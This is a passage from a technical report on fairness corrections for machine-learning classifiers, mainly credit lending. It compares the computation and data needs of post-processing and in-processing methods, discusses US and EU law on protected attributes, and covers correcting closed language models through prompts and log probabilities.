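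The check in step 4 also needs the best model for the average weights so far, so each round can take two full trainings. *Fair Regression* (2019), which applies a similar method to models that predict numbers, also counts two calls to the training algorithm per round.

If one run takes as long as ten trainings, the in-processing total becomes $10kmC$. The lender with 24 points would need 240 hours, compared with 2.2 hours for the two-stage pipeline. Much of that difference comes from the choice of in-processing method, and a comparison with FairGBM would give a saving much closer to the original factor of 10.9.

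### A correction that takes longer than training

The correction step can also be the slow part. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to apply a correction called xOrder to student records from a public college in Ontario. xOrder searches for the way to merge two groups' ranked scores into a single ranking that best balances accuracy against fairness between the groups.

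In their tests on the college's scores, running time grew roughly as $n^{2.36}$ and memory as $n^{1.80}$, where $n$ is the number of students, so doubling the number of students multiplies the time by about five and the memory by about three and a half. They extrapolated that the comparison they wanted, between 24,400 domestic and 17,738 international students, would take months of computation and over 100 gigabytes of memory.

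The researchers had first run xOrder on 100 students per group. The full groups are about 210 times larger, which multiplies the running time by roughly 300,000. Using small samples didn't solve the problem, because a group's results changed depending on which group it was compared with. The researchers left xOrder out of their study.

The estimate of months is extrapolated from smaller runs, and a faster implementation might reduce it. But gradient-boosted trees usually train on this many records in minutes, so even a large improvement could leave the correction slower than the training. In that case, shown in the last row of the first table, in-processing takes less computation however many settings the lender tries.

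Group thresholds scale much better. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) calculate in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* that finding thresholds for statistical parity takes time proportional to $n\log n$. The method repeatedly halves the range that can contain the right threshold and makes one pass through the scores each time. For 42,000 students, it needs about 16 passes.

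### Training once for every setting

In-processing doesn't always need a new model for every setting, although the formula assumes it does. YOTO ("you only train once") gives the network the trade-off setting as an extra input and varies it during training. One network then covers the whole curve, so the amount of training computation no longer grows with $m$. Sakata and Fukuchi point out that such a network typically has to be about twice as wide to match models trained separately for each setting. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the calculations between hidden layers, which the network performs for every decision.

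YOTO was compared with several other methods on two collections of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace, and on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. It had the poorest trade-off curves on all four by the main measure, the area that a curve covers. Using YOTO would therefore have saved training time but given worse results.

Their own method changes how the base predictor is trained so that thresholds applied afterwards recover more accuracy when the fairness tolerance is loosened slightly. Loosening the tolerance reverses decisions for people whose scores lie between the strictest fair threshold and the most accurate one. Reversals near the strictest threshold gain the most accuracy because those decisions were the most clearly wrong. The training therefore moves scores towards that threshold, as long as the predictions stay accurate.

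The lender trains this model once and finds new thresholds for each setting. Two in-processing methods in the comparison needed a new model for every point. Sakata and Fukuchi's method covered a larger area than either of them on CelebA and Adult, while one of the two did better on UTKFace and COMPAS. Training took slightly more computation than for ordinary thresholding.

This is no longer a strict two-stage pipeline, because the base predictor's training depends on the fairness goal. Changing the tolerance still takes little computation, but changing from statistical parity to another goal would require retraining the base predictor. The total computation becomes roughly $kC+kmc$, which is still much less than $kmC$ if the lender has few goals and many settings. The method also needs the person's group at decision time and handles only two groups.

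### The cost of each decision

An in-processed model usually takes no longer to make a decision than an ordinary one. A two-stage pipeline has to run the module as well, and the extra cost depends on its form:

- Group thresholds need only a lookup and a comparison.
- FRAPPÉ's linear module is so small that it adds less than 0.1% to the network's arithmetic.
- The fairness adjuster that Eberhard and colleagues tested was as large as the base predictor, so it would roughly double the work.

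In the example with 24 points, the split saves 21.8 hours of training. If the module adds a millisecond to each decision, the added time cancels that saving after about 78 million decisions. Few lenders would make that many, but an online platform that scores billions of items a day would do so within hours. For a closed language model, the extra work may include additional prompts, which require far more computation than a millisecond of arithmetic.

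Repeated corrections could also accumulate. Soen and colleagues avoid this with a module that multiplies the base predictor's logit by a factor. A small decision tree chooses the factor based on the person's features. If one correction multiplies an applicant's logit by 1.2 and a later one multiplies it by 0.5, the result is the same as multiplying it once by 0.6. The lender can therefore merge the two trees into one, although the merged tree may be deeper.

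Unlike most in-processing methods, exponentiated gradient produces a collection of models. The system picks one at random for each decision, so a decision takes no more arithmetic than usual, but the lender has to store every model.

### Large models

The timings by Ţifrea and colleagues and by Cruz and Hardt come from small models trained on tabular data. No comparable measurements seem to have been published for large language models, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Sakata and Fukuchi use a language model as their main example of a system that is too expensive to retrain when fairness rules change, but their experiments use photographs and tabular data.

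The closest case is *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), which corrects the predictions of closed language models with a linear program. The experiments used 15 tolerances, and each new tolerance required solving the program again but no further training of the language model. Users can't retrain a closed model, so there is no in-processing time for comparison.

Where the user can train the model, the formula suggests a saving close to $km$, because $C$ is very large and a simple module takes no more computation than before. This assumes that the alternative is to retrain the whole model. But developers often freeze the language model and train a small classifier on its embeddings, as in both methods in the comparison on toxic comments. In-processing then retrains only the classifier, so $C$ is small too and a module saves little computation.

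## What access to data and models a fairness module needs

A lender that buys its credit scores from a vendor can't retrain the model, so access matters more to it than computing time. Ţifrea and colleagues state that FRAPPÉ, like earlier post-processing methods, requires no access to the training pipeline or the training data. The lender never has to see the vendor's code, weights or training records, but it still needs data of its own, and how much depends on the method.

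In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) propose counterfactual averaging, which needs no fitting. The lender runs the base predictor twice for each applicant, once with each group label, and uses the average of the two scores.

In the table, "fitting" marks what the lender needs to fit the module, and "deciding" marks what it needs for each new applicant.

| | Group thresholds | FRAPPÉ | Fairness adjuster | CAFP | In-processing, for comparison |
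|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a yes or no from the vendor enough? | Yes, with less accuracy | No | No | No | No vendor involved |
| Scores | Fitting and deciding | Fitting and deciding | Fitting and deciding | Deciding | No |
| Features | No | Fitting and deciding | Fitting and deciding | Deciding | Fitting and deciding |
| Outcome labels | Fitting | Fitting, if the penalty uses them | Fitting, if the penalty uses them | No | Fitting |
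| Group labels | Fitting and deciding | Fitting, for some records | Fitting | No | Fitting |
| Freedom to query with a changed attribute | No | No | No | Deciding | No |
| Model weights | No | No | No | No | Control of the whole training |

None of the four modules needs the model's weights, so the central claim holds. Three need its scores, though, which is a problem when a vendor returns only decisions or a closed language model exposes at most log probabilities.

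Access to features is a less obvious obstacle. Group thresholds use only the score, the group and the outcome, whereas FRAPPÉ's correction is, by its own formula, a function of the features. Ţifrea and colleagues state the reverse when discussing their method's limitations, where they say that FRAPPÉ trains on predictions, groups and outcomes while earlier methods need the features. A lender that buys a credit score may hold little more than the score and an application form. It could fit a FRAPPÉ module to the form, because the formula doesn't require the module and the base predictor to use the same features. But if the form contains little information about either group or repayment, the module will have little basis for its corrections.

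### The data a lender still has to find

FRAPPÉ needs only features to keep the corrected scores close to the base predictor's, but it computes its fairness penalty on a second set of records that contains features, outcomes and group labels for the same people. For equal opportunity, the lender could not use outcomes from one file and group labels from another, because the penalty compares people in different groups who had the same outcome.

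Ţifrea and colleagues assume that both sets come from the same population, and leave the effect of a mismatch to future work. Lending data tends to violate this assumption. A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, so its outcome records leave out the applicants it rejected. A module for equal opportunity is most likely to change the decisions for rejected applicants just below the old cutoff. The FICO data that Hardt and colleagues used partly avoided this problem because it recorded late payments on any account.

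Statistical parity requires less. Eberhard and colleagues point out that a vendor can train the base predictor on one dataset and the lender can fit the adjuster on another, even one with group labels but no outcomes. They also give an example of a penalty that involves outcomes, the gap between groups in average overprediction. The outcomes cancel out of the calculation of how much the adjuster changes this gap. Without outcomes, the lender could therefore tell how far a correction moves the gap, but not how large the gap was to begin with or when to stop correcting.

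Small groups are as much of a problem here as for group thresholds. If a lender has complete records for 1,000 applicants, and 100 of them belong to group 2, of whom half repaid, then its estimate of group 2's true positive rate is based on 50 people. The standard error of that estimate can be as high as seven percentage points.

### When few records have group labels

Group labels are usually the hardest part to get. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fairness methods for incomplete data, reports that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta. Some job applicants withhold their gender in fields dominated by the opposite sex because they fear discrimination.

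Ţifrea and colleagues tested how well in-processing and FRAPPÉ work when group labels are scarce. They used the Adult income data and the MinDiff penalty to encourage equal false positive rates between men and women. Every training record kept its features and outcome, but the researchers kept group labels for either all, 1% or 0.1% of the records. Adult covers about 48,000 people, so the 0.1% version had fewer than 50 labelled people, probably about a third of them women.

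With all the labels, in-processing and FRAPPÉ had similar trade-off curves. With 0.1% of the labels, in-processing barely beat a baseline that gives the favourable outcome to people picked at random. Both methods still reached small gaps in false positive rates, but only FRAPPÉ also predicted income well.

In-processing failed because it overfitted the penalty. The network has 36,000 parameters, so it can close the gap among a few dozen labelled people by adjusting their scores, without treating men and women in general more equally. During training, the gap among the labelled people quickly fell to almost nothing while the gap on the test data kept growing.

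Stopping training early can limit overfitting, but in-processing has only one stopping point for both the prediction task and the fairness penalty. Predicting income well takes long training on tens of thousands of records, while the penalty starts to overfit much sooner. In a two-stage pipeline, the developer trains the base predictor for as long as accuracy requires, then chooses the module's size and stopping point separately. The module in this experiment, a network with one hidden layer and about 1,500 parameters, had a better trade-off curve without early stopping than in-processing had with it.

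The paper calls this a proof of concept, and it covers one dataset and one penalty. It also doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from separating the module from the base predictor and how much from the module's smaller size. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the module had many more parameters than there were labelled people. Testing a module as large as the base predictor would help distinguish the two effects. The advantage may also disappear when labels are less scarce. Ţifrea and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which in-processing methods showed no dramatic loss with labels for 10% of the records.

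The researchers could see that the module worked because they had group labels for the test data. A lender with 50 labelled records could fit the same module but couldn't reliably check the result. Its labels would also come from people who chose to disclose their group, who may differ from those who didn't.

### Scoring each applicant as a member of both groups

A lender that doesn't know an applicant's group when it decides can use an attribute-blind module such as FRAPPÉ's, but this may reward proxies, like the long hair in Lipton and colleagues' simulated hiring. Counterfactual averaging avoids learning a proxy. If $f(x,a)$ is the base predictor's score for a person with features $x$ and group $a$, the new score is

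$$\hat f(x)=\tfrac12\big(f(x,0)+f(x,1)\big).$$

Suppose the base predictor gives a woman a score of 0.46 and would give her 0.54 if she were recorded as a man. Her corrected score is the average, 0.50, and a man with an otherwise identical file also gets 0.50. The correction is always half the difference between the two scores, so it is small if the base predictor hardly uses the attribute.

Averaging removes the attribute's direct effect but leaves the effect of every feature that correlates with it. Arévalo and Oliva prove that averaging achieves statistical parity if the features are independent of the group. They acknowledge that this condition fails in all three of their datasets. In Adult, for example, education and marital status correlate with gender.

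They also claim that the gap in error rates after averaging is at most half the average difference between the two scores, and suggest using this bound to certify a model as fair. The bound can't be right in general. If a base predictor ignores the attribute, the two scores are identical and the bound is zero, yet the model's error rates can differ widely between groups. For example, the lender with one cutoff for everyone in the first table of this report uses a score that doesn't depend on the group, but its true positive rates are 89% and 57%. Averaging would leave those rates unchanged, and anyone relying on the bound would certify the lender as perfectly fair.

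The Adult results show how much depends on the base predictor:

| Base predictor | Accuracy before and after | Statistical parity gap before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.6% → 84.3% | 18.7 → 11.6 points |
| Random forest | 84.1% → 84.5% | 19.3 → 18.4 points |
| Gradient boosting | 86.9% → 86.8% | 18.5 → 16.5 points |

The large improvement for logistic regression is hard to reconcile with the method. When Arévalo and Oliva used only the score with the attribute flipped, the gap was 17.8 points. In an ordinary logistic regression, changing the attribute moves everyone's score in the same direction, and each person's average lies between their two scores. With one fixed cutoff, averaging should therefore leave a gap between 17.8 and 18.7 points. The gap was 11.6 points, which suggests that something else changed too, perhaps the cutoff. The small improvements for the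 two tree-based models are more plausible, since most of the gap probably comes through other features.

Arévalo and Oliva conclude that averaging balances fairness and accuracy better than group thresholds. On COMPAS with logistic regression, averaging kept accuracy at 66.5%, compared with 62.0% for thresholds. But averaging left a 13-point average gap in error rates, while thresholds left almost none. Their conclusion therefore compares the methods at different levels of disparity, one of the two errors that Cruz and Hardt found in earlier work.

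The module also needs more access than "black box" suggests. The base predictor must take the sensitive attribute as an input. Arévalo and Oliva give the example of a lender, subject to American credit law, that has bought a model that uses gender or age. The vendor must let this lender enter either value of the attribute, and the lender must run, and perhaps pay for, two queries per applicant. But American lenders generally may not use an applicant's sex, so few lawful credit models would accept it as an input.

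### Inferring the group

A lender can also estimate each applicant's group, for instance from a surname or address, and use the estimate in place of the real label. Wang and colleagues warn that a poor proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is.

Suppose each group has 100 applicants and the lender approves 60 in group 1 and 50 in group 2, a true gap of 10 percentage points. The proxy assigns 10 people from each group to the other. If its mistakes are unrelated to approval, six of the 10 people it moves out of group 1 were approved, as were five of the 10 it moves out of group 2. The measured approval rates are then 59% and 51%, a gap of 8 points.

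Now suppose the 10 people the proxy moves out of group 1 were all rejected and the 10 it moves out of group 2 were all approved. The measured rates become 70% and 40%, a gap of 30 points. A proxy based on address could produce this error if it assigned most people in richer areas to group 1 and the lender approved more people from those areas. The proxy is right for 90% of applicants in both cases, so the lender can't tell from its accuracy alone how far off the measured gap is. A module fitted to these estimates would correct too little in the first case and far too much in the second.

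Sometimes another attribute is more useful than an estimate of the legal category. Wang and colleagues mention that an audit of face-analysis software grouped people by skin type because racial labels are unstable and cover a wide range of appearances. Grouping by skin type suits a developer investigating why a system fails, but it may not answer a regulator's question about race.

### Leaving the labels with a third party

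An outside body that already has group labels, such as a statistics office or research institute, could fit the module for the lender. The lender would send it features, scores and outcomes under coded identifiers. The outside body would match them to its labels, fit an attribute-blind module and return only the module's weights, so the lender would never see anyone's group. Eberhard and colleagues suggest that having separate organisations optimise accuracy and fairness could also reduce conflicts of interest.

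Group thresholds fit this arrangement less well. The outside body could calculate the cutoffs, but the lender couldn't apply them without knowing each applicant's group, so the outside body would have to take part in every decision.

Matching people to outside records also introduces errors, because people who have moved or changed their name are harder to match, and some groups may be missing from the records more often than others. The module would then be trained on an unrepresentative sample, and the lender would have trouble noticing because it can't see the labels.

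### American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than another. Using a separate cutoff for each race or sex is disparate treatment on its face, even if it is meant to reduce a disparity. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids different cutoffs or adjusted scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

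The main statute in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies through Regulation B. Wang and colleagues note that lenders have to avoid discrimination without collecting or using an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is mortgages, where lenders must ask for some of this information so that regulators can monitor them, but still may not use it in lending decisions.

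On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a revision of Regulation B, in force from July 21. According to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, the revision effectively ends disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It also limits special purpose credit programs, which let lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups, by barring for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concludes that the change practically eliminates such programs for these lenders.

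The revision leaves in place the main legal risk of using a fairness module, because a lender that sets cutoffs by race can still face a claim of disparate treatment. It also removes much of the legal incentive to use one, because a lender that leaves a gap uncorrected now faces less legal risk under this Act. Other laws, including some state laws, may still impose liability for disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, cautions in its guide *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

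Attribute-blind modules are legally safer because the lender treats two applicants with the same file alike. But the developer still uses group labels to fit the module, with the aim of changing outcomes by group, and a court might regard that as disparate treatment too.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a lender can hold them under the ordinary data protection rules.

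The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, originally created an exception for correcting bias, but only for providers (roughly what this report calls vendors) of high-risk systems. Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk, so a vendor could use the exception but a lender that bought its score could not.

An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced the old exception with a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and providers and users of other AI systems. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Organisations can already rely on Article 4a, although most requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring don't apply until December 2, 2027.

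Processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
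- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data was not enough.

These conditions affect the choice of module. A lender can use ethnicity labels to fit an attribute-blind module and then delete the labels, although it would need new ones to monitor or refit the module. To use group thresholds, the lender would need every applicant's ethnicity for as long as the thresholds were in use, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete. The lender can fit thresholds from counts of repayments by score and group, so if someone else can supply anonymous counts, it may have trouble showing that it needs individual records.

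Because of the ban on access by other parties, a lender relying on Article 4a can't send its ethnicity labels to the vendor, whichever company is legally responsible for the result, or to an outside body to fit the module. The lender may still be able to send scores and features to a body that already has the labels, but that body would need its own legal basis for using the labels.

The digital rights group EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on special category data. The same conditions apply to the new users of the exception, so the clearest increase in risk is that many more organisations may now hold such data.

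Article 4a only permits organisations to process the data, and it does not require those it newly covers to look for bias. European and national discrimination law, not Article 4a, determines whether separate cutoffs for different ethnic groups are lawful, so a lender could be allowed to hold the labels but forbidden to use them in a decision.

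## Correcting a closed language model through its outputs

A company can use a general-purpose language model as a classifier by putting a comment or a description of an applicant into a prompt, asking "Is this toxic?" or "Will this person repay?", and treating the answer as a prediction. If the model is closed, the company can only send text through the vendor's interface and get text back. It can't use in-processing, because it controls neither the model's weights nor the training loss. It also can't train a small classifier on the model's embeddings, because the interface doesn't return them.

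A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some interfaces return the logarithms of the largest probabilities along with the answer. Suppose a lender asks for a single letter, A for "will repay" or B for "will default", and receives log probabilities of −0.36 for A and −1.20 for B. These correspond to about 70% and 30%, so the lender has a score that a fairness module can correct.

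### Asking the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues at Google tried this in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, the study whose results for embedding-based classifiers favoured in-processing. They asked PaLM 2 S, the smaller of the study's two PaLM 2 models, to answer Yes if a comment was toxic and No otherwise, then rescaled the probabilities of the two words to add up to 1.

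The test set had 21,577 public comments. Human raters had recorded whether each comment was toxic and which groups it was about, not which groups its author belonged to. The researchers counted a comment as toxic if even one rater did, so a false positive is a flagged comment that no rater found toxic.

The table gives each group's false positive rate divided by that of the majority group, which for religions is Christians.

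| Comments about | Prompted model | Classifier on the model's embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Jews | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| Hindus | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Transgender people | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Women | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Black people | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Asian people | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Buddhists | 0.75 | 1.08 |

If the prompted model flags 10% of the harmless comments about Christians, it flags 18.9% of those about Muslims. Both columns come from the same language model, but the results for some groups differ considerably between them. A company therefore has to measure the gap for its own classifier rather than rely on the model's general reputation.

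Atwood and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. The first asked the model to be as fair as possible, the second mentioned comments about religion, and the third named the group concerned. The prompts either left the ratio high, sometimes with slightly better predictions, or lowered it and made predictions worse. The paper reports a remaining excess of about 40% for both Muslims and Jews. That is little change from 48% for Jews, but it would be a substantial fall from 89% for Muslims, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that prompts had little or no effect on fairness.

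Such prompts are unlikely to help much, because equal false positive rates are a property of thousands of decisions, while the model handles one comment at a time and has no record of how often it flagged harmless comments about other groups. A prompt also has no equivalent of $\lambda$, so the company can't use it to increase fairness slightly. Still, the researchers tried only a few handwritten prompts on one model and acknowledge that more capable models might respond better.

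Newer evidence on prompts supports the same conclusion. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight prompt-based methods with eight conventional ones on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers. Most of the prompt-based methods add labelled examples to the prompt and control their mix, for instance by balancing groups and outcomes or by using only examples from the disadvantaged group. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the conventional methods were 48% to 60% better on the fairness measures and 11% more accurate on average. Using stronger language models didn't reverse the result.

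Earlier papers had reported good results for the same kind of prompt. Li and colleagues traced much of the difference to test sets with equal numbers of people from every combination of group and outcome. Such a test set gives all groups the same base rate, which removes one of the main causes of disparity. Switching to balanced test sets improved the measured fairness of the prompt-based methods by 36% to 138%. A company that evaluated its prompts this way would overestimate their fairness for real applicants.

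### Adding a correction to the answer

Atwood and colleagues got better results from a module in the style of FRAPPÉ. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ be the language model's probability of answer $y$ for comment $x$, and let the module produce a second distribution $\pi_{\text{mod}}$ over the same answers. The corrected probability is

$$\pi_{\text{fair}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{mod}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{mod}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

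Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding logits, so this is FRAPPÉ's added term in a different notation. A module output of 50% leaves the language model's probability unchanged. If the language model gives "Yes" 60% and the module gives it 30%, the products are 0.18 for "Yes" and 0.28 for "No". The corrected probability of "Yes" is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or 39%, so the comment is no longer flagged at a cutoff of 50%.

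The researchers fitted the module with FRAPPÉ's objective and used MinDiff as the penalty.

They compare the fairness module to controlled decoding, a technique for steering the text that a language model generates. A second model estimates how much reward each possible continuation will lead to, and the system makes those with higher estimates more likely while staying close to the original model. In the fairness module, the continuation is a single Yes or No, and low disparity replaces reward. The analogy is limited because disparity exists only across many texts, while a reward can usually be computed for one.

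The module narrowed the gap for the prompted model too, without a severe loss of predictive performance, measured as the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one.

In this test the module's input was the language model's own embedding of the comment, which a closed interface would not provide. The researchers therefore tried embeddings from a small public model, trained on Google News, that represents any text as 128 numbers. The trade-off curve was only slightly worse. A customer thus needs the log probabilities and its own embedding model, which takes very little compute to run. The module also narrowed the gap when the researchers moved it to a larger PaLM 2 model, though performance fell further.

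### Asking for the group as well

The language model can also supply the group information that an attribute-blind module needs. Xian, Wan and Zhao developed this idea in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (August 2025), using the theory of the best fair rule to determine which questions to ask the model.

For statistical parity, as explained earlier, a lender needs the probability that an applicant repays and the probability that she belongs to each group. For equalized odds it needs the two jointly. Let $r_{ay}(x)$ be the probability, given her file $x$, that she is in group $a$ and has outcome $y$ (1 for repaying, 0 for defaulting). Let $p_{ay}$ be the share of all applicants in that group with that outcome, and $h(x)$ the probability that the lender approves her. Then

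$$\text{gap in true positive rates}=\mathbb E\Big[h(x)\Big(\frac{r_{11}(x)}{p_{11}}-\frac{r_{21}(x)}{p_{21}}\Big)\Big],$$

$$\text{gap in false positive rates}=\mathbb E\Big[h(x)\Big(\frac{r_{10}(x)}{p_{10}}-\frac{r_{20}(x)}{p_{20}}\Big)\Big].$$

The error rate also depends on the file only through these four probabilities, since approving her is right with probability $r_{11}+r_{21}$ and wrong with probability $r_{10}+r_{20}$. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the prices the lender puts on the two gaps, the best rule approves her when

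$$r_{11}+r_{21}-r_{10}-r_{20}\;>\;\mu_1\Big(\frac{r_{11}}{p_{11}}-\frac{r_{21}}{p_{21}}\Big)+\mu_0\Big(\frac{r_{10}}{p_{10}}-\frac{r_{20}}{p_{20}}\Big).$$

This rule compares a weighted sum of four numbers with zero. If the language model got those four numbers right, the lender would lose nothing by ignoring the rest of the file. Xian and colleagues add a little random noise to the probabilities to avoid ties, which would otherwise have to be broken at random.

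The method obtains the four numbers and uses them in five steps:

1. Ask for the outcome. For the Adult data, the prompt lists a person's details and asks whether their income is above or below $50,000.
2. Ask for the group once under each possible outcome. One prompt adds that the person earns more than $50,000 and asks for their sex, and another does the same for $50,000 or less.
3. Multiply the answers to get the joint probabilities.
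4. Recalibrate these with a logistic regression on records for which the company knows both group and outcome.
5. Fit a small fair classifier to the recalibrated probabilities.

Take the applicant with a 70% chance of repaying. If the model puts the chance that she is in group 2 at 40% supposing she repays and 60% supposing she defaults, the joint probabilities are:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
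| Repays | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| Defaults | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |

Recalibration matters because a language model's probabilities depend more on its training text and the wording of the prompt than on this lender's customers. For example, only 55% of the applicants it scores at 70% might repay. Xian and colleagues spent little effort on the prompt's wording because the logistic regression corrects such errors, though the regression cannot add information missing from the model's answers.

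They tried three algorithms for the last step: a linear program that finds the weights in the rule above, MinDiff with a small neural network, and exponentiated gradient with a logistic regression. The last two are in-processing methods, but here they train only the small classifier, so the language model stays frozen.

The method requires asking a language model to guess people's race or sex, and Ţifrea and colleagues object to such estimates on ethical grounds. A company that knows each person's race or sex when it makes a decision can skip those questions and needs only one prompt per case.

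### What the extra questions cost

With $K$ possible outcomes, the method takes $1+K$ prompts per case, which is three for a yes-or-no outcome. On Adult, the researchers used 2,000 records for fitting and 2,000 for validation, so the method needed 12,000 queries before the first real decision. Each decision afterwards takes three queries instead of one.

The company could ask everything in a single multiple-choice question, with options such as "repays and is in group 1". This takes fewer queries, but separate questions are simpler and may get better answers.

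Other shortcuts depend on the data. One task is to identify a person's occupation from a biography, with 28 possible answers, so the full method would need 29 prompts. Biographies usually reveal sex through pronouns, whatever the occupation. The researchers therefore treated sex and occupation as independent given the text, which reduced the prompts to two.

Another problem was that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned log probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so some of the 28 occupations could be missing. The researchers assigned those a log probability of −50, which makes their probability effectively zero. This fix is crude because a missing occupation could be nearly as likely as the twentieth token. If that token has a log probability of −8, or a probability of about one in 3,000, using −50 for the missing occupation may distort the logistic regression that follows. Filling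 in −8 would be less extreme, since no missing token can be more likely than the last one returned.

### Results on five datasets

Xian and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o and three models with public weights: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 27 billion. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Prompts per case | Probabilities per case | Training records |
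|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 3 | 4 | 2,000 |
| ACSIncome | The same, from newer census data | Five racial categories | 3 | 10 | 10,000 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Black or white | 3 | 4 | 2,000 |
| BiasBios | Occupation, from a biography | Sex | 2 | 56 | 20,000 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Religions mentioned | 6 | 64 | 20,000 |

To compare whole trade-off curves, they gave each one a score. Let $T(u)$ be the best accuracy at disparity $u$, $b$ the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, and $v$ the disparity of the most accurate classifier. The score is

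$$\frac{\int_0^v (v-u)\,\max\big(0,\,T(u)-b\big)\,du}{\int_0^v (v-u)\,(1-b)\,du}.$$

It is 0 for a method no better than the constant answer and 1 for perfect accuracy without disparity. The factor $v-u$ gives more weight to accuracy at low disparity.

The method generally beat an uncorrected classifier with some of its answers randomly replaced by a constant one, and more capable language models tended to score higher. For the three open models, the few probabilities also gave better scores than the embeddings. The paper shows the scores only in charts, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

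A good score on CivilComments is weak evidence of how a system treats rarely mentioned groups, because the disparity measure multiplies each group's gap by the share of comments that are harmless and mention that group. If that share is 2% and the group's false positive rate is 20 points above average, the group adds only 0.004. The most accurate classifier had a disparity of 0.007, although Atwood and colleagues found large differences between religions in data from the same source.

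The researchers also tested whether the questions about groups were needed by leaving them out. Results got worse in nearly all cases, with exceptions on three datasets. On COMPAS, the model's answers identified race with a balanced accuracy of only 66%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the answers added little. On BiasBios, the probabilities of the 28 occupations alone identified sex with 88% accuracy, so a separate question was hardly needed. A company can run the same check on a sample and may find that it needs fewer prompts.

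### When few labelled records exist

The method is most useful to a company with little data. On Adult, Xian and colleagues varied the number of training records from 100 to 20,000 and fitted the linear program to three kinds of input: Llama's four probabilities, the 97 columns of the original table, and Llama's embeddings (4,096 or 8,192 numbers, depending on model size).

Below about 1,000 records, the four probabilities gave the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because a classifier with so few inputs has little room to overfit. Adding more records soon stopped improving this classifier, and the original table then gave the best results. With plenty of data, the embeddings did best. The researchers infer that the four probabilities leave out useful information, which would happen if the language model's estimates were far from the best possible.

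A customer of a closed language model can't use its internal embeddings, so the real alternative for tabular data is an ordinary model trained on the table. On Adult, logistic regression trained on a few thousand complete records did better than the language model, which agrees with the findings of Li and colleagues. A stronger model, such as gradient boosting, might have overtaken the language model with fewer records. A newer language model might supply better probabilities and stay ahead until more records were available.

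Two features of the experiment make the small-data result look better than it should. Even with 100 training records, the researchers used 5,000 labelled validation records to decide which classifiers to keep, and a company with only 100 records would not have those. The Adult dataset has also been public since 1996, so the language model's training data may have included it, which wouldn't happen with a lender's private files. The method has fewer alternatives for text, where no table of features exists.

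### Interfaces that no longer return log probabilities

Newer models have superseded PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and many of them don't return the numbers these modules need. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, still lists the version of GPT-4o that Xian and colleagues used, with a cap of 20 log probabilities per token. For later models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they switch off the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates before answering. Two of these models don't allow developers to switch reasoning off.

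| Model | Log probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Up to 20 per token |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| Gemini 3 models | No |
| Claude models, through the interface compatible with OpenAI's software | No |

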